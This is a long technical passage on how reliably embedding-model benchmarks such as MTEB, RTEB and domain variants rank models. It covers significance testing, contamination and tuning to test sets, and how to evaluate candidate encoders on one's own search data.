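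*MTEB-BR* applied Holm's method to its ten leading models. Six of the 45 pairs differed at the 5% level before the correction, but only one pair, the two Voyage models, did afterwards. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested whether the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro can replace embedding models on MTEB tasks. Gemini led the best embedding model, Octen-8B, by 0.3 points overall, with an interval of −2.4 to 3.1. Of five comparisons by category, classification and retrieval were significant at 5%, but only classification passed the corrected threshold of 1%. Embeddings led by 5.6 points in classification, a clear difference that was not visible in the overall average.

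Comparing two models chosen in advance needs no correction, but picking the top model from a list does, because its score is more likely to contain good luck than bad. If ten equally good models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score is on average 1.5 points too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on language model leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, it estimated that the top two models' shared score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

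One correction resamples the tasks, reranks all the models each time, and measures how far the winner's score on the resampled tasks exceeds its score on the original tasks. A simpler remedy is to choose the model on half the queries and measure its score on the other half.

### How many places can be told apart

*MTEB-BR* provides the most direct evidence for embedding models. It compared 93 models in pairs and checked whether the same model had the higher average in more than 95% of resampled task sets. Of the 4,278 pairs, 78.7% met this criterion, but only about 3% of neighbouring pairs in the ranking did, or roughly three of 92. The criterion is lenient because it corresponds to a 90% interval for the difference and doesn't correct for the number of pairs.

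The benchmark can separate the models into about a dozen groups, and the six best models are all in one group. The average scores of two models in that group typically differ by 0.5 points, but the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Separating such a pair would take about (1.96 · 5/0.5)² ≈ 380 tasks.

An interval for a model's rank is easier to interpret than one for its score, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues. The score of gemini-embedding-001 has an interval of 60.6 to 75.3, which would seem to make it indistinguishable from dozens of models. But an easy set of tasks raises everyone's score, and the interval for its rank is only 1 to 5:

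| Rank on *MTEB-BR* | Model | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gemini-embedding-001 | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1 to 12 |
| 6 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 1 to 23 |
| 10 | SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 4 to 27 |
| 15 | Linq-Embed-Mistral | 6 to 33 |

Even these intervals may be too narrow. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals for ranks contained the true rank only 66% of the time when some models were equally good, compared with 98% when none were. They recommend running a paired test between each model and every other, then counting the significant differences. If, out of 50 models, 3 are significantly better than a given model and 30 are significantly worse, that model's rank is between 4 and 20. With Holm's correction, these intervals were right 98% of the time even with ties.

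Larger benchmarks can separate smaller gaps. Tateno resampled the 551 retrieval tasks of HAKARI-Bench within their 35 source benchmarks. A model's average had a margin of about 2.1 points, yet models at least 1 point apart almost never swapped places, again because they were scored on the same tasks. The leader, 1.1 points ahead, stayed first in all 2,000 resamples. The next three models, within 0.2 points of one another, swapped places in 31 to 45% of resamples, close to the 50% expected by chance. This procedure keeps the source benchmarks fixed, and some of them overlap, so the uncertainty for new kinds of retrieval task is larger.

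### What to report

- The difference between the two models with a 95% interval, as well as the two scores.
- The claim: better on these datasets, or on tasks of this kind.
- The unit of resampling (items, datasets or groups of related datasets), the number of units and the number of resamples.
- Whether the comparison is paired, and the scores per item and per dataset, so that others can repeat it.
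- The number of seeds and training draws, and the spread across them.
- The number of models and comparisons, and the correction used.
- For a ranking, an interval for each model's rank or groups of models that the data cannot separate.

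## Training on benchmark data and tuning to the test

A significance test can show that a lead is larger than chance would explain, but it assumes the benchmark is equally new to both models. If a developer trained one model on the benchmark's datasets, or chose which version to release by its score on them, that model's lead can be statistically significant and still disappear on new texts.

### How a benchmark gets into a model

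There are four main routes, and they differ in how much of the gain survives on new texts. The examples use Banking77, the collection of customer questions to an online bank:

| Route | Example | Gain on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | The encoder trains on the test questions and their labels | Possibly none, because the encoder can score well by memorising them |
| Training on the training split | The encoder trains on the 10,000 or so training questions | A gain on questions to the same bank |
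| Synthetic data that resembles the benchmark | A language model writes thousands of new banking questions for training | A gain on banking questions, perhaps little elsewhere |
| Selection by test score | The developer trains 50 versions and releases the one with the highest test score | Only the part that isn't luck |

Contamination usually means test items in the training data. It can happen by accident, because public test sets are on the web and many encoders start from language models trained on web text. *Maintaining MTEB* describes training on the training splits as the more nuanced problem for embedding benchmarks. On Banking77, MTEB's few-shot probe learns 77 classes from 616 questions. An encoder trained on the full training split already places questions of the same class close together, so its probe benefits from thousands of labels that other models don't get under the protocol.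 The high score is accurate for that bank's questions, but it is weak evidence of how the encoder would handle unfamiliar categories.

Octen has been unusually open about using synthetic data to prepare its embedding models for RTEB, a retrieval benchmark covering law, finance, healthcare and code. It generated millions of query-document pairs for those four fields and all the benchmark's languages, adding misspellings to imitate real users. It then trained a separate model for each field and averaged their weights. The largest Octen model ranked first on RTEB. The method Octen describes doesn't use test items, and a law firm might well benefit from the resulting model. But because Octen prepared for exactly the fields in the benchmark, the score is a poor guide to the model's performance in other fields, such as agriculture.

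A developer can inflate a test score without training on benchmark data, by using the score to choose the training mixture, the stopping point or a favourable prompt. The previous section showed that picking the best of ten models inflates the winner's score. The inflation grows faster when a developer combines many small improvements. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, half of them duplicates, and 100 systems guess the labels at random. The luckiest system gets about 54% right. If the developer reverses the answers of every system that scored below 50% and then lets all 100 vote, the vote gets about 60% right on the test set but still only 50% on new pairs. The developer never saw a test label, but the 100 scores contained enough information about the labels to raise the result by 10 points.

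When developers choose the model version with the highest test score, only part of the gain is luck, because their changes are better than random guesses. But developers rarely publish how many versions they tested, so nobody else can estimate how much of the gain is luck. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing between versions on separate development data and running the test set once at the end.

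### MTEB's zero-shot score

A zero-shot result is one on a dataset that the model did not train on. *Maintaining MTEB* defines a model's zero-shot score for a whole benchmark as

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where n_train is the number of benchmark datasets on which the model trained and n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark. With 2 datasets out of 41, the score is 1 − 2/41 = 0.95, or 95%. This is the score of e5-mistral-7b-instruct on MTEB(eng, v2).

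The score z helps to judge how much training on benchmark datasets could have raised a model's average. If such training raises the result on each dataset used by g points, the mean over all datasets rises by (1 − z)·g. With g = 10, that is 0.5 points for a model with a score of 95% and 5 points for one with a score of 50%. The effect on a single task family can be much larger. If the two datasets belonged to a family of three, a gain of 10 points on each would raise the family average by 6.7 points.

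*Maintaining MTEB* plots average performance against the zero-shot score for the original English benchmark. The highest-ranking models had trained on benchmark tasks, and the paper warns that lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar data. The plot alone can't prove this, because the developers who used the most benchmark data may also have had better models to start with. A fairer way to compare two models is to use only datasets that neither trained on. MTEB(eng, v2), which Enevoldsen and colleagues call a zero-shot benchmark, leaves out some of the datasets most often used for training, but developers can still train on the rest.

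### Why MTEB stopped hiding models

At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% or with unknown training data. The MTEB contributor x-tabdeveloping (2025) proposed the code for this filter in *Zero shot*, and others then argued over how to treat models with undisclosed training data. orionw wanted to remove them, arguing that showing them would encourage developers to keep their data hidden. The maintainer Kenneth Enevoldsen feared that a strict filter would leave the leaderboard too empty and drive users to the unfiltered view or to another leaderboard. As a compromise, the default view kept the models with unknown data but marked them with a warning sign.

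This created a bad incentive, because a model disappeared from the default view if its developer admitted to training on one of the 41 datasets, but stayed if its developer disclosed nothing. Users objected that the filter penalised transparency, and the maintainers replaced it with a finer-grained display of how much benchmark data each model had trained on. That seems right, since the score is only as reliable as the disclosures it is based on. The leaderboard has since been redesigned again, and according to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, users can still see whether a model trained on benchmark data.

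In the same discussion, orionw suggested that companies could certify that they had neither trained nor validated their models on a benchmark, without revealing their training data. This would cover choosing a model by its test score, which the zero-shot score does not account for. However, outsiders could not check this claim.

### What the zero-shot score misses

The largest gap is undisclosed training data, which leaves n_train unknown for many commercial models. Even an honest developer may not know whether the web text used to train the underlying language model included a test set.

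Near-copies of test data can also go unnoticed. The MTEB catalogue has several versions of Banking77, and a developer could collect the same questions from another website. Such a copy counts as benchmark data only if someone recognises it and records the connection. Automatic searches for overlapping text can miss copies too. Frank and Afli cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter language model to the level of GPT-4 on the benchmarks, and standard detection methods failed to detect the contamination.

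The formula also gives every dataset the same weight, so training on 100 examples from a dataset lowers the score as much as training on all of it. A model's entry in the MTEB package can record which split its developer used, including the test split, but training on the test split lowers the score no more than training on the training split. Enevoldsen remarked in the 2025 discussion that the scheme made no provision for models trained on a test set.

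A high zero-shot score is thus weak evidence that benchmarks did not influence a model, while a low one is a good reason to check the model on other data. In the same discussion, Luke Merrick, whose team built the Arctic Embed models, said the team had found that open models which did well on MIRACL, a popular multilingual retrieval benchmark, were much less competitive on the little-known CLEF benchmark, which they had not trained on. This older comparison comes from a competitor, and the two benchmarks differ in more than their popularity, so it suggests overfitting but does not prove it.

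### Rewording the test texts

Frank and Afli's PTEB directly tests whether an encoder depends on familiar wording. A language model, gemma3-27b, rewrites the test texts, and the evaluator scores the encoder on the new versions using the original labels. Frank and Afli did this six times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Rewriting takes about 0.27 seconds per text on their hardware, so six versions of 10,000 texts would take about four and a half hours.

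They tested five encoders, three of which date from before 2025. On nine English STS datasets, the scores fell by 3.9 points on average. The drop was largest on STS12, where it averaged 10.5 points:

| Encoder | Nine STS datasets, original | Nine STS datasets, reworded | STS12, original | STS12, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 67.9 |
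| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 81.5 | 78.8 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 72.6 | 61.9 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 69.3 | 67.6 | 63.5 | 55.0 |

The order by overall average stayed the same, but Qwen3's lead over e5-mistral shrank from 3.5 points to 1.1. On STS12, e5-mistral rose from third place to first and Qwen3 fell from first to third.

Outside STS, the average drop was 5.8 points on Banking77, 3.1 on a clustering task, 3.6 on summarisation and between 0.6 and 1.3 on pair classification, reranking and retrieval. Frank and Afli suspect that classification depends on keywords, which rewording removes. They trained the Banking77 classifier on the full training split, following the 2022 paper, so the drop could differ under MTEB's few-shot protocol.

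The obvious objection is that the rewording may have changed the meaning. If it did, the human similarity ratings no longer fit the texts, and even a perfect encoder would lose points. The size of this effect depends on how far the true similarity of a pair drifts from its old rating. If the drift has a standard deviation of σ_d and the ratings have one of σ_r, a perfect encoder's Pearson correlation falls from 1 to

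$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_d^2/\sigma_r^2}}$$

If ratings vary by 1.5 points on the scale from 0 to 5 and the drift is 0.5, the correlation is multiplied by 0.95. An encoder with a correlation of 0.85 would fall to 0.81, a loss of more than 4 points on MTEB's scale. This drift could therefore account for the whole average drop.

Frank and Afli had four language models rate how close the English paraphrases were to the originals, and the averages ranged from 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5. Three of the four were not Gemma models, so a model's bias toward its own output can't explain the high ratings. People rated 50 paraphrases in each of eight other languages, with two ratings per paraphrase, and the average was 4.05.

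These checks rule out wholesale changes of meaning, but not the small drift that the calculation requires. Frank and Afli set their threshold for an acceptable average rating at 3, which on the SemEval scale means that something important differs or is missing. Ratings fell below 3 for 16% of the French pairs and 30% of the Hausa pairs. Nobody rated the English paraphrases, which had the largest drops. The automatic check is also weak on STS12, where gemma3-27b's similarity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.75, compared with 0.83 on average.

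Differences between encoders are more convincing than the average drop because all five received the same paraphrases. Qwen3 lost 5.0 points on the STS datasets and e5-mistral lost 2.7. If changes in meaning had affected all the encoders equally, these two would have lost nearly the same amount, so Qwen3 seems to depend more on the original wording. That could come from exposure to the test texts or from a general sensitivity to word choice. Heavier rewording produced larger drops for four of the five encoders, which is consistent with both explanations and also with a change of meaning. Frank and Afli say they don't claim that any model is more overfitted than another.

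They do argue that the larger drops in English, 2.7 points across all the tasks compared with 1.2 in other languages, suggest overfitting to the English benchmark. But the two averages come from different datasets and partly different encoders. On STS17, which has both English and multilingual versions, Qwen3 lost 3.6 points in English and 3.1 in the other languages, so the gap nearly disappears for this model. Rewording a dataset that appeared after the encoders' release would be a better control. If scores fell just as much there, memorised test texts could not be the cause.

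PTEB also can't detect every kind of benchmark influence. An encoder trained on Banking77's training split has learned the dataset's 77 categories, and a reworded question still belongs to one of them, so most of that advantage would remain.

### Private test sets and RTEB

Secret test data protect against more of these problems. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) presents a beta version of the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), which combines 20 open datasets with 13 private ones. Anyone can download the open datasets and repeat a result. The MTEB maintainers run models on the private datasets themselves, and of the private data they publish only a description, some statistics and sample items.

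Private test sets make selection by test score much harder. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul points out that a developer with a lot of computing power can't climb the private part of the leaderboard alone, because the maintainers have to run each test. The drawback is the extra work for the maintainers. The number of submissions matters as well, because secrecy would offer little protection if the maintainers accepted 50 versions from one developer and returned every score.

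Hugging Face explains that a large drop from the open to the private datasets would suggest overfitting, and reports that some models show one. In the results that Octen published, however, all 18 models with both scores did better on the private datasets. These are some of them, with nDCG@10 multiplied by 100:

| Model | Open | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.53 | 81.57 | +2.04 |
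| voyage-3-large | 74.34 | 82.77 | +8.43 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.10 | 78.38 | +5.28 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.18 | 80.75 | +8.57 |
| NV-Embed-v2 (2024) | 58.05 | 66.91 | +8.86 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct (2023) | 50.90 | 70.91 | +20.01 |

The median gain of the 18 models from open to private data was about 10 points. The private datasets must therefore be easier for these models, so a model can be overfitted to the open data without its score dropping on the private data. Comparing gains between models removes this difference in difficulty. Octen's model gained only 2 points. Octen presents its similar scores on the open and private data as proof of true generalisation, but tuning to the open data would also produce a small gain.

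Models with high open scores have less room to gain, so comparing them with a closely related model is more informative. Octen built its models on the Qwen3 series, and its 8B model beats Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 6.4 points on the open datasets and 3.2 on the private ones. About half of the improvement carried over to the private datasets, which suggests that the model is better overall but also somewhat adapted to the open datasets.

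The private and open datasets also differ in language. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, but only four of the 20 open ones include languages other than English. One reader of the announcement observed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets and multilingual ones better. NV-Embed could therefore have lost its lead over e5-mistral because of language coverage as well as overfitting. A cleaner design would split each new dataset at random and publish only one half, so that a model that had seen neither half would have the same expected score on both.

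### Whom a private benchmark has to trust

Users have to trust the people who hold the private data. Hugging Face says all maintainers have promised not to publish models trained on the private datasets and to test on those datasets only through public channels. Octen objected that only some competitors had access to the data, and that access could help even a developer who did not intend to cheat. The Hugging Face profile of Frank Liu, an author of the RTEB announcement, lists both the RTEB group and Voyage AI, which sells embedding models, as organisations. This overlap of roles is not evidence of misuse.

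The scores can't settle the dispute, because Voyage's model gained 6.4 points more than Octen's on the private datasets, which could mean either that Octen had tuned to the open data or that Voyage had an advantage on the private data. Gemini's model gained about as much as Voyage's, so Voyage's gain isn't unusual by itself. Octen had an interest in the outcome, because its model led on the open datasets and Voyage's led on the private ones.

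Some of the private material is not very secret either. Hugging Face names several of the public sources in its descriptions, such as TAT-QA and FiQA for finance. One Japanese dataset consists of 8,750 laws from a government website, with the titles as queries and the texts as documents, and a developer could build a very similar dataset from that description. To test a commercial model that runs only on its owner's servers, the maintainers have to send the private texts to that company, although they can withhold the relevance judgements.

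Keeping test data private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Touché showed how much missing judgements can distort a retrieval ranking, and researchers could discover this only because the data was public. Hugging Face acknowledges that one private German dataset relied partly on BM25 similarity to match queries with documents. This may favour systems based on shared words, but only the maintainers can measure any such effect.

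After Octen's complaint, MTEB removed the private average from the RTEB tables and stopped counting private tasks in the Borda ranking. MTEB described the removal as temporary, but the same notice was still on its RTEB page on 30 November 2026. Octen has called for more organisations to contribute private datasets and for an open system for managing them.

The "Mean (Task)" column now shows the average over the open datasets alone, so it isn't comparable with earlier RTEB results. In Octen's figures, this change lowers voyage-3-large from 78.1 to 74.3 and moves it from third place to fourth by that average.

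## Whether benchmark scores predict results on a user's own data

A benchmark ranking helps a user only if the models rank in roughly the same order on the user's own task and texts. The scores themselves can all be higher or lower. Studies have checked how well the order holds from one task family to another, and from general benchmarks to a single language or field.

### Agreement between task families

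Gaps as extreme as SimCSE's in 2022, with 79 on STS but 22 on retrieval, have become rare among released models. *The Embedder's Dilemma* gives scores for 26 encoders in five families. For 24 of them, the family averages have these Spearman correlations:

| | Clustering | STS | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Clustering | | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| STS | | | 0.67 |

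The table leaves out GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, whose scores seem to result from a set-up fault. GritLM found the right passage for only 1% of the queries in a French dataset, and e5-mistral scored 45.9 on STS12, where Frank and Afli measured 75.8. Including both models would raise the correlation between STS and retrieval scores to 0.74.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of ρ means that the better of two random models in one family is also the better one in the other with probability

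$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

For STS and retrieval, the probability is 74%, compared with 50% by chance. Among the ten encoders with the best overall scores, the correlation falls to 0.43 and the probability to 65%. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranks 7th of the 24 on STS and 20th on retrieval, while SFR-Embedding-2 ranks 23rd on STS and 10th on retrieval. The gap has narrowed, probably because developers now train on many kinds of task, but an STS score is still a poor way to choose a search model.

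The gap reappears when an encoder has no such training. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) compares four ways of extracting embeddings from the same language model, Mistral-7B. Their ranking by STS average was the reverse of their ranking by retrieval average. The method that ranked first on STS averaged 68.5 there and 7.8 on retrieval, while the one that ranked last on STS averaged 53.6 and 24.8.

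Classification scores can be just as misleading. On *MTEB-BR*, the Portuguese language model BERTimbau-large ranks 3rd of 93 on classification without being fine-tuned for embeddings. Four such models, including BERTimbau, average 0.26 on retrieval and reranking, half the 0.52 average of general multilingual encoders.

Even two tasks from the same family can rank models differently. Across the 93 models, the average correlation between tasks was 0.67 within a family and 0.51 across families. Among clustering tasks, it was only 0.47. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found that the most consistent models reached the top ten in only six or seven of nine families. A factor analysis in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) needed six factors to describe the MTEB leaderboard, which also counts against a single general ability.

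### From general benchmarks to one language or field

The best evidence that rankings transfer comes from tests in another language rather than in a specialised field. *MTEB-BR* compared the ranks of 55 models on the multilingual leaderboard with their ranks on tasks written in Brazilian Portuguese. The correlation was 0.75, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.89. By task family, it ranged from 0.62 for clustering to 0.80 for STS, with retrieval at 0.74. By the formula above, if two models were picked at random, the one ranked higher on the multilingual leaderboard would also rank higher in Portuguese 78% of the time. Models outside the global top tier rarely led in Portuguese, so the leaderboard works as a first filter.

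Leaderboard rank can still be a very poor predictor for a single model. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B ranked 3rd of the 55 models on the multilingual leaderboard and 49th in Portuguese. The paper suggests that the leaderboard relies heavily on English and translated data. A set-up problem could also explain the low Portuguese rank, because the same model has the second-best retrieval average in *The Embedder's Dilemma* and was among the most consistent models in Spanish in the study by Gjorgjevikj and colleagues.

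For finance, Tang and Yang (2025), in *FinMTEB*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They assembled 64 financial datasets in English and Chinese and compared general models' ranks on the English ones with their ranks on MTEB:

| Task family | Rank correlation with MTEB |
|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.60 |
| STS | 0.30 |
| Retrieval | 0.30 |
| Reranking | −0.10 |
| Pair classification | −0.30 |
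| Clustering | −0.70 |
| Classification | −0.80 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Tang and Yang conclude that a good MTEB result does not necessarily predict a good result in finance. But the comparison includes too few models to show much. They list seven, though the published p-values fit a calculation with only five. With five models, a correlation has to reach 0.9 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.8 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with the agreement found for Portuguese.

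Their second argument is an analysis of variance, in which the switch from general to financial data explained more of the variation in most families' scores than the choice of model did. This shows that the two sets of data differ in difficulty. If every model lost 20 points on financial texts, the analysis would find a large effect of the field, but the models would rank the same. Whether the ranking changes depends on the interaction between model and field, which the published analysis leaves out.

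A bag-of-words model, which only counts words, scored 0.485 on financial STS, while the best neural encoder scored 0.438. Tang and Yang attribute this to the standard phrases and technical terms in annual reports. On retrieval, the bag-of-words model scored 0.21 and the best encoder 0.75.

Two legal benchmarks can rank the same models differently. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) has ten datasets from six jurisdictions, and MTEB has its own legal benchmark. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large leads Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B by 70.8 to 69.9 on MLEB but trails it by 59.4 to 62.2 on MTEB's legal benchmark. The OpenAI scores come from published results and the Qwen scores from a new run, so differences in set-up could explain part of the reversal. Still, a firm that searches contracts has little reason to assume that a ranking based on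 court judgments applies to its documents.

In chemistry, how well benchmark scores transfer depends on the kind of text. Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2024), in *ChemTEB*, tested 34 models on 35 datasets and plotted the scores against MTEB's, but did not publish rank correlations. Most models did better on chemical retrieval than on MTEB's retrieval tasks, whose questions come from other subjects. But when the task was to match a molecule's name or description with its structure written as a string of symbols, the best F1 was 0.006. General encoders had evidently learned almost nothing about that notation, and general leaderboards would not have shown this weakness.

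A specialised model is not automatically the answer. These results are for older models, but they agree across fields:

- In chemistry, two BERT models adapted to chemical and materials texts ranked no higher than ordinary BERT, and far below general encoders.
- In medicine, ClinicalBERT scored 15.5 on a question-answering dataset on which four general encoders scored 70 to 73, according to *Med-gte-hybrid* (2025). Models made by fine-tuning one of those general encoders on clinical texts scored slightly higher on most of the six tasks, and the best of them led on every task.
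- SciBERT, trained on scientific papers, scored 0.06 on medical retrieval in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025), where the general encoder bge-base scored 0.38.
- In finance, Tang and Yang fine-tuned e5-mistral on synthetic financial data. Classification rose from 0.645 to 0.757 and retrieval from 0.675 to 0.711, while clustering and summarisation got worse.

Starting from a good general encoder appears to matter more than whether a model is labeled for a particular field. Developers evaluated their own models in several of these studies, and overlap between test and training data can also distort comparisons between fields.

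### Language models instead of embeddings

A user could also skip embeddings and give the task directly to a language model. *The Embedder's Dilemma* compared ten language models with the 26 encoders on subsets of 37 MTEB tasks. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.6 over the five families, and the best encoder, Octen-Embedding-8B, averaged 77.2. The tasks were designed for vectors, so the language models needed a different procedure for each family:

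| Task family | Language model | Encoder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best encoder in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Chooses a label for each text, without examples | Nearest neighbours in the full labelled training set | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| Clustering | Reads all the texts in one prompt and assigns each to one of k clusters | k-means with the same k | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| STS | Rates each pair on the dataset's own scale | Cosine similarity | 88.5 | 88.8 |
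| Pair classification | Answers yes or no for each pair | Cosine similarity, with the best threshold on the test data | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Retrieval | Reads the whole collection in the prompt and picks documents | Ranks documents by cosine similarity | 64.5 | 56.0 |

Although the totals are nearly equal, scores on individual tasks differ widely. On duplicate support questions, most encoders scored above 99, while the language models scored 79 to 87. On entailment, the language models scored 89 to 97, while 17 of the 26 encoders had exactly the same score, 84.8. This would happen if the best threshold accepted every pair. In clustering, Gemini led the best encoder by 13 points on Reddit posts but trailed it by 18 on long Stack Exchange texts.

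The comparison is reasonably fair for someone choosing between these exact pipelines, but it doesn't isolate what the models can do. In classification, the encoder has thousands of labelled examples, while the language model has none. A user without labelled data couldn't use the nearest-neighbour method. In the paper, adding five examples to Gemini 3 Flash's prompt reduced its accuracy on Banking77 from 83% to 17%. Five examples can't cover 77 classes, so this is little evidence of how the model would perform with a few examples of each class.

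Retrieval favours the language models instead. The collections contain only 82 to 415 documents, few enough to fit in a prompt, and the score is recall@1. A company with a million documents would first need an encoder or BM25 to make a shortlist. The paper also tested this arrangement, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B to make the shortlist. On seven tasks from BRIGHT, whose queries take some reasoning, reranking by a language model raised nDCG@10 from 22.3 to 35.1. On five ordinary BEIR tasks, the encoder alone scored 63.1, and every reranker lowered that score. Language models have improved since, so their advantage on difficult queries may have grown.

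One pass through the benchmark cost $154 with Gemini and $0.11 with the encoder, a ratio of 1,431. The Gemini figure uses the provider's prices, and the encoder figure assumes a rented GPU running at full speed. At the price of a commercial embedding service, the ratio would be 338. For the language models that reason, written reasoning accounted for 28 to 81% of the cost. The gap is smaller with cheaper models. Using April 2025 prices, *FuDoBa* (2025) found that prompting cost between 2.3 and 575 times as much as embedding the same text.

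### Testing candidates on one's own data

The remaining uncertainty is a good reason to test models on the user's own data. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) notes that a custom test collection fits the user's field closely but is expensive to build and gives results that are hard to compare with earlier work. That comparison hardly matters to someone who only has to choose a model.

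The test should follow the task family that matches the use. Routing emails to departments calls for classification with the company's own labels, and merging duplicate tickets calls for pair classification with realistic negatives. For search, suppose the shop from the earlier sections has 20,000 help pages and shows customers five results per query. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the candidates.** Take three encoders that do well on retrieval, in the right language, and are affordable. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of British case law, draws its candidates from both the general and the legal leaderboard, which is sensible for any specialised field. Add BM25 as the word-matching baseline.
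2. **Draw the queries.** Take 380 different queries at random from recent search logs and remove personal details. Set 50 aside for development and keep 330 for the test. If one query in ten has no answer in the help pages, about 300 usable test queries remain. Questions that staff write while looking at a page are a poor substitute, because they tend to repeat its words and so favour BM25.
3. **Fix the set-up.** Use each developer's recommended prompt, prefix and similarity function. Use the development queries to catch faults such as a missing prefix and, if necessary, to choose between two prompts. Write down the choice before running the test queries.
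4. **Search the full collection.** Embed all 20,000 pages, so that the hard negatives stay in the test.
5. **Judge the results.** Pool the top five pages from all four systems and hide which system found each one. If overlap leaves about ten different pages per query, 380 queries need 3,800 judgements. At the speed of the annotators in the Touché study, that takes 38 to 57 hours. A second person should judge about 300 of the same pairs to show how often people disagree.
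6. **Compare the systems.** Compute nDCG@5 for each query and a paired interval for each difference. Count the queries with no relevant page separately.
7. **Measure cost and speed.** Record the time and price of embedding the collection, the storage, and the delay per query at the busiest expected load.

With 300 queries, the margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is about 3 points if the scores vary as in the earlier example. A much smaller test is risky. On the 50-query dataset in *MTEB-BR*, a single model's score has a standard error of 3.5 points. Tateno closely reproduced BEIR's ranking with small datasets, but that ranking averaged scores across 13 datasets, and the shop has only one.

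Suppose the shop gets these results, which are invented:

| System | nDCG@5 | Storage for 20,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder L, 8 billion parameters, 4,096 coordinates | 0.68 | 328 MB |
| Encoder S, 0.6 billion parameters, 1,024 coordinates | 0.67 | 82 MB |
| Encoder M, 0.3 billion parameters, 768 coordinates | 0.57 | 61 MB |
| BM25 | 0.55 | None |

L's lead over S is well within the margin, so the shop has no good reason to pay for the larger model. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding cost six times as much to run as the 0.6-billion version. Storage is trivial at this scale, but 10 million pages would take up 164 GB with L and 41 GB with S. M isn't clearly better than BM25, and its score of 0.57 might have looked acceptable without that baseline.

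The shop should then read the queries on which S fails and BM25 succeeds. If many of them contain product codes or exact names, combining the two rankings may help. The shop can test this after judging any new pages in the combined top five. If the queries instead require reasoning across a page, a language model could rerank the shortlist for only those queries.

Relevance judgements don't measure whether customers solve their problems. If the shop has enough traffic, it can send half its visitors to the new search and half to the old one, then compare how many in each group still contact support.
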